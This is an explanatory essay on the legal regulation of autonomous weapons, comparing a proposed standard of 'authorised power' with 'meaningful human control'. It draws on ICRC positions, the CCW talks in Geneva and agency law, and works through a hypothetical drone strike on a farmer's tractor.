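# Authorised power as a legal standard for autonomous weapons, compared with meaningful human control

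## Autonomous weapons and the question of who is responsible for them

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Landmines are a crude and very old kind, since a mine explodes when somebody steps on it, without anyone deciding at that moment that it should. Newer kinds include drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect something that matches a stored description of an enemy vehicle. Governments have debated since 2014 whether such weapons need their own rules. Much of that debate is about responsibility, because it is not obvious who should answer for a strike when no person picked the target.

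### How these weapons work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the process behind this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A human user activates the weapon, which can then select and strike targets without further human input. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and it strikes when the readings fit its target profile. A target profile is a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. This process does not require artificial intelligence, and a mine can carry it out with a spring.

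The definition excludes drones that steer themselves but strike only what a person has picked, and missiles that lock on to a target somebody has already defined. The ICRC also excludes software that recommends targets to human staff. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the news agency AFP that a debate limited in this way is "very narrow", since armies increasingly use AI to generate targets for people to approve (AFP report in Gulf News, November 2026).

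*Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British non-profit Article 36, contrasts applying force to a "where and when" with applying it to a "what". A gunner who fires an ordinary shell does the first, because a person has judged that the enemy is at that place at that time. An autonomous weapon does the second, but its sensor can only detect a rough proxy for the intended target. A typical anti-personnel mine has a profile of anything that presses down with more than about 10 kilograms, which includes soldiers but also much else. Anti-vehicle mines, at around 150 kilograms, are set off by fewer unintended things. A profile based on engine heat may fit a civilian lorry as well as an armoured car, and a commander who does not know this cannot judge what the weapon will do when both are on the same road.

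The user of an autonomous weapon can choose the target description, the area and the length of time, but not the individual target or the exact moment and place of the strike, which depend on what passes in front of the sensors after activation. In a statement to diplomats in Geneva, *Autonomous weapons* (2021), the ICRC called this process the source of the humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns about the weapons. The same process is also much of their appeal, because it lets an army hit things whose position it does not know, and faster than a person could aim.

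Militaries have mostly kept their use of autonomous weapons within tight limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and under the watch of an operator who can call off an attack. Mines are the main exception to these limits. But the limits are loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in "offensive" systems meant for a wider range of targets. Analysts cited in the AFP report say that Russia has deployed autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that the United States has deployed them in attacks on Iran.

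### The rules of attack and whom they bind

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no general rule about autonomous weapons, but its rules on attacks apply to every strike by an autonomous weapon. Three of those rules matter most here.

- **Distinction.** Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering are off limits too.
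- **Proportionality.** Nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution.** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. That includes doing everything feasible to verify the target beforehand, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

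These rules bind the parties to the conflict, which are States and organised armed groups. Because those are abstract entities, people have to carry out the rules in practice, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses some of the precautions directly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The weapon has no duties. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in 2020 government experts considered a statement that the law places obligations on States, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines".

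Autonomy puts time between the human judgement and the strike. An army that requisitions a civilian lorry to carry soldiers turns it into a military objective, but only while the soldiers are using it. A user who activates a weapon in the morning cannot be sure whether the lorry will be a military objective in the afternoon. People change status even faster. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire; the two movements might look similar to a sensor. Proportionality has the same problem, since the number of civilians near a target depends on where and when the strike happens, which the user does not know.

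The ICRC holds that, when activating the weapon, the user must make sure that every strike it could carry out will be lawful, whoever or whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and for the whole period of operation. The user must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. In the ICRC's view, nobody can do this honestly without strict limits on the type of target, the area and the duration. The user also cannot leave precautions to the machine. A self-deactivation feature does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, and the law may require the user to choose a different weapon if it would let a person step in and spare civilians.

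Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that starts at activation, reasoning that humans must make the legal assessments and that activation is their last chance to do so. If the attack instead began when the sensors found a matching target, there might be no person involved at that moment, and it would be hard to say who was supposed to apply the rules.

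### The responsibility gap

Suppose a commander orders the launch of an armed drone that will patrol a stretch of road for two hours. Its target profile is the heat and outline of a tracked armoured vehicle. Reconnaissance has found no civilians, and the drone has passed its tests and its legal review. After ninety minutes, a farmer drives a crawler tractor on to the road, and the drone registers a match and attacks, killing the farmer. The commander had no particular reason to expect a tractor. The operator followed an order that looked lawful, and the engineers built the profile the army had asked for. All of them contributed to the death, but none of them intended it, and possibly none of them was careless.

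Writers on the subject use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous weapon causes wrongful harm and no one can fairly or legally be held responsible. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the loss of human responsibility among the main arguments against autonomous weapons, along with the fear that they support extrajudicial killing and make wars more likely.

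How often such a gap would arise is a separate question. If the farmers in the example used the road every evening, the commander would have activated a weapon that could reasonably be expected to hit civilians, which the ICRC would call an indiscriminate attack. It says the same of a user who activates a weapon without knowing what could trigger it. In both cases, the person who activated the weapon is responsible in the ordinary way. If instead nobody could have foreseen the tractor, one might say that the death was a terrible accident, of a kind that artillery also causes, and that there is no wrong for anyone to answer for.

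The real gap lies between these cases, where harm ought to count as wrongful but the relevant knowledge was scattered among designers, testers, lawyers and commanders, and no single person knew enough to deserve blame. People disagree about how large this gap is. The title of Paola Gaeta's talk at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting referred to the "alleged" responsibility gap (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2016). Unpredictable weapons surely widen the gap, particularly those that use machine learning and can change how they function after activation. However, the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be unlawful from the outset because their users cannot limit the effects.

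States are a partial exception. According to Digital Watch, the government experts agreed in 2022 that a State is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve these weapons. The farmer's family can therefore complain about a State, at least if the strike was unlawful, but this rule does not identify the person who did wrong.

### The talks in Geneva

The main forum for this debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons through a series of protocols. In 2013 its member States agreed to hold informal meetings of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The third involved 34 experts over eight sessions, according to Gizmodo Australia. By then delegates were debating the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks",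 coined by the organisation Article 36. The organisation noted in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) that different people had used the phrase in different ways.

At the end of 2016, the member States replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Any CCW State may take part, and other States, international organisations and campaigners may attend. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a text. At the first session, participants disagreed about definitions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, some wanted to discuss only future systems, while others wanted to include weapons already in service.

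The group made more headway on responsibility. Its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) traced the points at which people shape what a weapon does, from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment afterwards. Accountability was meant to apply at every stage. That is a fair description of how weapons come about, but it also shows why blame can be so hard to place, since a great many people are involved. The same report listed ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 the group added one more and dropped the word "possible", and that November the CCW States adopted all eleven.

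Principle (b) matters most here. It requires States to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and to consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle. Principle (d) adds that accountability must be ensured under international law, including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Under the new principle, (c), the interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law. The amount and kind of interaction depend on the context and the weapon.

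The principles are not a treaty, and the States affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions. Richard Moyes (2019) of Article 36 complained that the first principle, on the continued application of humanitarian law, "adds nothing", because one could take it for granted. Principle (b) adds a little more, because it rules out the excuse that the machine was responsible. But it does not identify who must keep the responsibility or specify what that person must have known, controlled or approved.

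This vagueness was deliberate. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, recount how States argued over the wording at the 2019 session. Most States used the term "human control". Australia and the United States objected that "control" could mean different and even contradictory things, and the United States preferred "human judgement". Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and others proposed compromise terms, including "human authority". At the United States' insistence, the group deleted "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its report. States could therefore agree that a human must be responsible without settling what makes someone responsible.

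Progress after that was slow. The experts failed to agree on a substantive report for the 2021 Review Conference. In 2023 they agreed that States should, where necessary, limit the targets these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations. The CCW States then told the group to write elements of a possible instrument, and the group's chair circulated a draft in 2024. That draft has since led to a two-year process to develop an instrument, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the November 2026 conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

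### The missing link

Any legal standard for autonomous weapons has to define what principle (b) leaves open, which is the link between a person and a weapon's act that makes the act lawful and makes someone answerable for it. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee the other. In the tractor example, the commander may have complied with every rule and still be unable to tell the farmer's family who is to blame. A standard that ensures someone is recorded as responsible may also do little to make the strike lawful.

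The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Group of Governmental Experts in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough knowledge, judgement and influence over a weapon's use of force, usually over each attack. Authorised power has no settled definition in law or diplomacy. Under a working definition, force would be acceptable only if an identifiable person or body, legally competent to authorise it, has done so within stated limits and answers for it.

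## What authorised power means

No published definition of authorised power as a standard for autonomous weapons has been found, so its meaning has to come from older law on authority and delegation. That law covers when one person may act for another and what happens when they exceed their authority. The working definition requires a competent grantor, stated limits and somebody who answers for the result. Estate agents and government ministries already work on these terms, but the terms are harder to apply when a machine acts instead of a person.

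### Close relatives in the Geneva debate

Governments have expressed similar ideas. At the first informal CCW meeting, in May 2014, the United States said that "weapons systems don't make decisions", according to Wareham's (2014) *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the American view, any authority stays with the people who set the criteria for an attack, and the machine carries out their decision by matching its inputs against those criteria.

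Israel gave more detail a year later. According to a second *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), its delegation expected human judgement at every stage, from research and programming to testing, review, approval and the decision to employ the weapon. Approval and the decision to employ are authorisations in the ordinary sense, but Israel presented them as occasions for judgement. That is a weaker requirement than a rule that makes a strike unacceptable without a valid approval.

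In 2016, the British position was that responsibility lies with the human operator and "flows up the chain of command", according to the next *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016). This covers about half of what authorised power would require, because it leaves out the authority that runs down the same chain. The recommendations from that meeting listed "the issue of delegation" of lethal force as a subject for further talks but proposed no rule on it.

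American diplomats have since said that the key issue is whether machines help "effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators (quoted in Miller, *Command Responsibility*, 2021). This is close to authorised power, but a person can intend a strike without having the authority to launch it. A lieutenant who launches a drone against orders intends the strike as fully as one who has permission, and a reliable drone will work equally well for either.

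The closest concept to authorised power comes from academic work. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people can authorise an autonomous system's actions in advance, rather than in real time, through a contract about a future situation. Devitt calls this method an "advance control directive" and intends it for operations that run faster than real time, as well as very slow ones. Authorised power also places the legally important act before the strike. However, an ordinary legal contract needs parties who can take on obligations, which a weapon cannot do, so the parties would have to be people, such as a commander and the unit that operates the weapon.

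### An order taken apart

Suppose the drone that killed the farmer flew under a written order from brigade headquarters. The order allows the company commander to use one armed drone against enemy armoured vehicles on the road between the bridge and the mill, from 14:00 to 16:00, to stop reinforcements from reaching a village. Observers must report the road clear of civilians, and brigade may cancel the permission at any time.

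The company commander holds the power to begin an attack. The operator who launches the drone acts on the commander's order and has no such power. If the operator launched it without that order, the strike would be unauthorised even if it hit a tank and broke no rule on attacks. Authorised power would therefore exclude some strikes that international humanitarian law allows.

An authorisation could not permit strikes that the law forbids. A brigade commander can grant only the powers of that office, and nobody in the chain of command, including the government, has a legal power to attack civilians.

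The scope of the grant consists of its target, place, time and purpose. The target is the hard part for autonomous weapons, because the order covers "enemy armoured vehicles" while the weapon's target profile covers things with a certain heat and outline. The farmer's tractor fit the profile but was outside the order. Presumably the order should prevail, since it records what brigade agreed to. Whoever turned the order into a profile, or accepted a profile they knew to be crude, would then be at fault for the mismatch. Brigade could instead authorise the profile itself, and permit attacks on anything hot and tracked with roughly the right shape. Brigade would then be more honest about what it was granting, and many officers would probably hesitate to sign such an order.

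Unlike scope, conditions can stop being met after launch. A road may be clear at 14:00 and busy at 15:00. Someone must keep checking and be able to act on what they see. Otherwise, the condition applies only at the moment of launch.

Withdrawing permission raises a similar problem, because cancelling a commander's permission does not stop a drone that is out of radio contact. A human patrol normally turns back when headquarters tells it that permission has been withdrawn. For a weapon that cannot receive that message, the grantor has to limit the permission in advance to a short time or a small area, and accept that it cannot in practice be revoked between launch and expiry.

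The last element is answering for the result. At a minimum, the company commander should answer for how they used the permission, and the brigade commander for having granted it. The working definition does not settle what "answer" means. It might mean explaining the decision to an inquiry, or facing discipline or a criminal trial. A standard that required only an explanation would be much weaker than it sounds.

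### Agents, and machines that cannot be agents

Lawyers know this structure best from agency, the branch of law that lets one person act for another. When a family asks an estate agent to sell its house, the family is the principal and the estate agent is the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, describes a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Soldiers are not quite agents in this sense, because they are organs of a State and cannot turn down the job as an estate agent can. But the same questions arise about what they may do with the power given to them.

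An autonomous weapon cannot agree to anything. It has no legal personality, so it cannot hold rights, owe duties or be a party to a court case. A comment in the *Restatement* classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. On this view, a commander who sends out a drone has used a tool rather than appointed an agent. Agency law then applies to the weapon only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because it shows what a human subordinate normally contributes.

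**Actual authority** is the authority that the principal gave the agent. It is partly express and partly implied. An estate agent told to sell a house, for example, has implied authority to show buyers round it. Human agents fill in the rest by considering what the principal would want. A soldier ordered to stop armoured vehicles would not fire on a farmer on a tractor, even if the order made no exception for tractors. A drone that works from a target profile cannot make that judgement, so its user must either foresee the exceptions a soldier would make unprompted or restrict the area and time of its use until exceptions become unlikely.

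**Apparent authority** protects only outsiders who rely on an appearance of authority that the principal created. If a shop puts a man behind its till, customers may assume that he can sell them things, and the shop cannot undo a sale by revealing that it had privately forbidden him to make it. The farmer relied on no such appearance, so the doctrine does not help the family.

Soldiers who rely on an autonomous weapon can give it authority that no superior has approved. Bryant Walker Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, warns that people who expect an automated system to confine an attack to lawful targets may be more willing to start one. Smith argues that this reliance implicitly delegates more authority to the system, even if the system works. Under a standard of authorised power, such reliance should not count as a grant of authority, however well the weapon has performed.

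**Acting beyond one's powers**, which lawyers call *ultra vires*, also works differently for a machine. An estate agent who sells the family's furniture along with the house has gone beyond what the family authorised, and the family can sue. A drone that strikes outside its order has not disobeyed anyone, so any inquiry has to examine the people involved. The profile may have been broader than the order, the machine may have malfunctioned, or somebody may have used it in the wrong place. A government cannot escape responsibility by calling the strike unauthorised. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on State responsibility, the conduct of a State's organs counts as the State's own even if they exceed their authority, provided they were acting in their official capacity.

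Under the **presumption against passing on a delegated power**, someone who has been given a power is presumed unable to delegate it to someone else (usually stated in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*). Courts set the presumption aside where the grantor allowed the power to be passed on or must have expected it. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an official had signed an order requisitioning a factory under a power that belonged to a minister. The English Court of Appeal accepted the official's signature because ministers could not do all such work in person and remained answerable to Parliament for it.

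The usual reason for the presumption is that the grantor chose somebody for their judgement. Strictly speaking, using a machine does not pass the power to anybody, but the reason can still apply. If brigade trusted the company commander to judge which vehicles were military, and the commander simply relied on a heat reading, nobody exercised the judgement that brigade was counting on. A careful grantor would therefore specify whether the holder may leave the final selection to a machine, and silence would count as a refusal.

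Some people think even express permission would not be enough. Wareham reports that Michael Biontino, who chaired the 2016 CCW meeting, saw a shared perception that States should not delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention". The ICRC's 2014 report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* records the stricter view that respect for human dignity requires the decision to kill to remain with people.

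### Who holds the power

The word "power" is ambiguous. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld used it to mean the ability to change legal relations, as people do when they make a contract. In ordinary speech, a weapon has power because it can destroy things. "Authorised power" could therefore mean power granted to the weapon, to the person who uses it, or to the State.

Soldiers might naturally say that a drone is "authorised to engage", and engineers speak of a computer's authority within a control system. There is also a more serious case for treating the weapon as the recipient of the power. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, argues that autonomous weapons act as both weapons and fighters because they select and engage targets, whereas the existing rules were written for humans. The case would be strongest for the sort of weapon the United Kingdom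 described in 2016, which could understand a commander's intentions and the reasons behind them, because it would resemble a subordinate far more than a landmine does.

Even so, understanding an order is different from owing a duty to follow it. A parliament could make a drone a legal person, as the law already does with companies, but unlike a company, a drone has no assets to lose and no directors whom a court can question. As one speaker put it in Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, "machines are not legal agents". Principle (b) of the CCW's guiding principles also rejects any transfer of accountability to machines. Granting the power to the weapon would leave the responsibility gap open and give everybody involved a document to cite when denying responsibility.

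Locating the power in the State avoids this problem. States have some legal rights to use force, most obviously in self-defence under the UN Charter, and their constitutions determine who may order it. Additional Protocol I also gives combatants a right to take a direct part in hostilities. The chain of authority in a State's armed forces begins with the State's legal power to use force.

This reading is, however, far too coarse a standard for particular strikes. Every attack by a State lawfully at war would count as authorised, whoever launched it and on whatever information. Organised armed groups are bound by international humanitarian law, but no State has granted them the right to fight, so all their strikes would be unauthorised and the standard would give them no reason to prefer a careful strike to a careless one.

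On the most defensible reading, authorised power belongs to the person who uses the weapon or orders its use. That person's competence then comes from the State's right to use force, and the weapon is only the means. This reading fits existing law, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, described commanders as "the people upon whom the law bears". The reading also fits the way armies already control weapons, through ranks and orders, and some national policies that require official approval. Finally, it identifies a person with whom investigators can start.

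One weakness of the standard is that several people may hold parts of the same power. The standard is also still hard to apply to armed groups, since the legal competence of their commanders is open to dispute. A more basic weakness is that permission does not give an officer knowledge. Nash, speaking for Article 36, wanted commanders to make deliberate, case-by-case judgements about the legality of individual attacks. An officer can hold a valid permission without making any such judgement, unless the permission requires it.

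### When a lawyer hears "control"

Authorised power and meaningful human control differ less than their names suggest. Smith, a law professor who has worked mainly on automated vehicles, points out that people understand "control" differently. An engineer who is told that an automated car is under control might picture sensors and actuators in a real-time loop. A lawyer might think of "a broad grant of authority from human to machine", similar to the relation between principal and agent. The public might imagine runaway cars.

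A lawyer who hears "control" in this way could take "meaningful human control" to mean that somebody gave the weapon limited authority and remained its principal. That is very close to authorised power. The two ideas also overlap because the *Restatement* makes the principal's control part of the definition of agency. But Smith does not use the term "authorised power" or propose it as a standard. Smith gives the lawyer's interpretation as an example of how "control" causes confusion, and that interpretation places the authority in the machine, where it is hardest to defend.

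Other areas of law combine the two ideas without that mistake. Two treaties on road traffic require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. As Smith reads an amendment to one of them, drivers still meet this requirement if they can override or switch off the vehicle's automated systems. Systems that comply with international vehicle regulations do not even have to allow an override. Smith also distinguishes being able to control something from actually controlling it. The American securities regulator's definition of "control" depends on possessing power, whether or not anyone exercises it. By that definition, a commander who could recall a drone but never looked at the screen would control it. The commander would also hold authorised power over it, and the choice of description would not make the farmer any safer.

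"Control" can have a narrower meaning in other areas of law. A commander's criminal responsibility for other people's war crimes depends on a strict idea of "effective control", and international courts have disagreed about how much control a State must have over an armed group before the group's acts count as the State's own. If diplomats borrowed that stricter meaning for autonomous weapons, "control" would differ even more from authorised power.

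Smith also describes weapons that make it hard to say where control lies. Some advanced cluster munitions release smaller charges that each look for a single target and destroy or deactivate themselves if they fail. One can say that a person launched an attack and the machine narrowed it, or that the machine chose its own targets. Israel's Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into them, fits either description. Authorised power still works fairly well as a standard here, because an investigator can compare what the order allowed with what the weapon hit without deciding which description is right. But brigade could not authorise an attack on an entire district and rely on the machine to exclude the hospitals, because the permission would cover targets that brigade had no power to attack.

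The two standards also differ over machines that restrain people. Launch codes prevent most people from firing nuclear missiles, and Smith suggests that digital boundaries might one day stop soldiers from targeting hospitals. Smith worries that strong support for human control could make such restraints look suspect, since they reduce the discretion of the person holding the weapon. Smith quotes Jeffrey Lewis of the Monterey Institute for International Studies, who says the US Air Force generally resisted technical safeguards during the early Cold War for fear that they would make the weapons harder to use in a conflict. The standard of authorised power does not count against such restraints. Launch codes enforce it, since even a crew in full physical possession of a missile needs the code to fire.

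Smith would prefer people to describe the whole control system they intend. The description would cover the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs, as far as a human designer has fixed them, and the authority of human or computer agents over whatever remains open. A good authorisation would contain much of the same information. If advocates of meaningful human control understood control this broadly, it could include most of what authorised power requires.

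There is still a reason to keep them separate. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous control is human control* suggests that, if the ethical objections to autonomous weapons are persuasive, it may be better to require a minimum of human involvement separately than to mix it up with control. The same could apply to authorisation. An inquiry into the farmer's death could establish within an hour who signed the order, what it allowed and whether it was still in force. But a valid signature would not show whether the company commander understood that the drone might mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and finding that out would take much longer.

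## What meaningful human control requires

Advocates of meaningful human control care most about what the company commander understood when launching the drone and what the commander could still do about it afterwards. They disagree about how much understanding and ability to intervene are enough, and whether one person needs to have all of both.

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to 2013, when the organisation Article 36 used it in a report on British policy. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists three things Article 36 asked for at the time. People planning an attack should have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the weapon's likely effects; a person should start the attack by a positive action; and whoever assessed the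 information and carried out the attack should be accountable for the outcome. By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme of the talks in Geneva.

### Two premises

Article 36 arrived at the phrase "meaningful human control" by considering what autonomy takes away. Many of the weapons under discussion were hypothetical, so it seemed easier to discuss the role people should keep than to discuss what future machines might be able to do. The requirement rests on two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

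The second premise matters more than the first. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate it with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what the weapon is hitting. The first premise alone would not rule this out, because a human fires every shot. The first premise is also closer to a report of opinion than an argument, and anyone who doesn't share the opinion would need further reasons to accept it, from the law on attacks or from human dignity.

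"Meaningful" only marks a threshold. Article 36 accepts that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" could be used instead, and that any of these words would need the same further definition. American policy, for example, uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36 prefers "meaningful" partly because it implies human meaning "rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic". This preference gives a reason to doubt authorised power as a standard, because a signed authorisation is administrative.

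### What the person must know and be able to do

Article 36 later expanded its list to four elements. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) explained them in more detail for delegates in Geneva.

Roff and Moyes hold that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should respond in expected ways, and when it breaks it should not cause the harm its designers wanted to avoid. Ordinary users in the field, rather than ideal ones in a laboratory, should be able to understand how it works.

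The user should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. In the tractor case, the company commander knew what brigade wanted and had a report on the road, but did not know that a tractor would match the target profile. Other people and machines may supply the information, but Article 36 insists that at some point it must be brought together so that somebody can make an informed judgement.

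Meaningful human control should include timely human judgement and action, and the potential for timely intervention, because information goes out of date. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system or process to intervene. This makes the requirement much looser, since an automatic cut-out would seem to satisfy it.

Finally, the commander should be accountable, and so should the wider organisation that builds and maintains the weapon and supplies the information. Roff and Moyes want accountability to work in advance as well as afterwards, because people who expect consequences tend to take more care.

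Area and duration, two of the things that determine control, are easy to measure. Article 36 argues that in equally complex environments, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and so less under control. Complexity also matters, because a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small town.

Horowitz and Scharre began from the other end, with weapons that armed forces already use. They looked at infantry raids, air combat, air strikes, naval missiles and automatic defences against incoming rockets, and considered what made human control in these cases seem adequate. They ended up with three conditions:

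- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

The ability to call off an attack was deliberately left off this list. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed a stricter standard, under which a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be recalled. A definition that hardly any weapon in history has met cannot help to identify what is new about autonomy.

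The reply succeeds against the requirement of "full" awareness. It is weaker against the requirement of recall, because a rock is in the air for a second or two, while the drone in the example patrols for two hours, during which much more can change. In Article 36's version, the need for intervention grows with the length of the operation, which suits this difference better than either a universal duty to allow recall or no duty at all.

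Horowitz and Scharre also treat accountability as a consequence of the other conditions, since people who decide knowingly and with enough information are responsible for what they do. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, doubts that accountability follows. A well-trained operator might make an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, and the weapon might then do something that amounts to a serious violation, even though nobody acted wilfully. Investigators could identify the person in control, but Crootof thinks that nobody could be convicted under international criminal law.

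### Control that varies with the weapon

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think the search for a single level of control is a mistake. They derive three functions for the human from the main objections to autonomous weapons. As a "fail-safe actor", the human stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the human meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that decisions about people's lives are made by someone capable of moral judgement.

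How much control these functions require depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses between them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
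5. A program selects and attacks targets using goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

Under their proposal, levels one and two would apply to every weapon by default. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. If a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and the setting is orderly enough, level four supervision might suffice. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned behaviour, would move the requirement back towards levels one and two.

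They would exclude level five unless the weapon's area and time of operation are so limited that the targeting decision still belongs to the person who launched it. They would allow a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but not the brigade's drone, which operates alone for two hours on a road that farmers use.

Only levels four and five involve autonomous weapons in the usual sense, so the default amounts to a ban on them, with exceptions that other States must accept. Amoroso and Tamburrini are also wary of level four because people tend to trust a machine's choice too much when their only job is to overrule it.

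The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018, neither of which mentions operators. Under the **tracking** condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the **tracing** condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

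The drone fails the tracking condition. Brigade ordered the strike to stop reinforcements, but the drone would have fired on any hot, tracked vehicle, whether or not the vehicle was carrying them. The drone may also fail the tracing condition, because perhaps nobody knew both how crude the profile was, as the engineers did, and that the commander was responsible for the strike, as the commander did.

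The button-presser with the light bulb also fails this condition, despite taking part in every shot. But an unsupervised machine could in principle pass if it responded well enough to the right reasons, which some campaigners would find alarming. The condition is also hard to test, because an army would have to show that the machine tracks those reasons in situations nobody has thought of yet.

### Each attack or the whole operation

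Article 36 called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". It bases the focus on individual attacks on the rules on precautions, which require the people who plan or decide upon an attack to judge whether a specific objective offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 infers that people must make this judgement for each attack, and that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without it. According to Roff and Moyes, an order from the operational or strategic level does not satisfy the requirement. If it did, a general could approve a campaign as lawful overall even though it contained many unlawful strikes.

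The Dutch government took a broader view, under which commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this works only for targets the planners already know about and can locate, not for those a weapon finds after launch. Horowitz and Scharre are less sure that there is one right level at which to exercise control. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the raid, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether to fire. They regard all three decisions as significant and meaningful.

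Requiring control over each attack is difficult because nobody has settled how much counts as one attack. Lawyers accept that one attack can include several explosions and several targets. Suppose the drone destroys an armoured vehicle at 14:20 and another at 15:40. The commander's judgement at launch covers both strikes if they belong to one attack, but if they are two attacks, the second needed a separate judgement, which nobody made.

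Article 36 acknowledges that existing law does not resolve this. It fears that as weapons cover more ground, armies will interpret "attack" more broadly, until a single legal judgement covers much of a campaign. It wants the requirement of control to counter this tendency. But a rule requiring control over attacks cannot by itself limit the size of an attack. States would probably also have to agree on limits to an attack's area and duration.

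Article 36 argues that a machine cannot set its own military objective "without human authorization based on a human legal judgment". The requirement of a human legal judgement goes further than authorised power, since a grant of power can be valid without one.

### Control in use and control by design

People also disagree about when control happens. Roff and Moyes describe three layers: design, purchase and training before a conflict; the attacks themselves; and accountability afterwards. They want control in all three, but they consider control over the attacks most important, and the other two layers largely support it.

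Engineers tend to give more weight to the early stages. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, points out that real-time supervision is often impossible because an enemy may jam the radio, a missile may arrive too quickly, or there may be more machines than people to watch them. The only control available may then be limits set in advance on where, when and how the machine can act. The paper cites the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who goes further and suggests that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because a supervisor with a stop button may not understand why the machine is behaving as it does.

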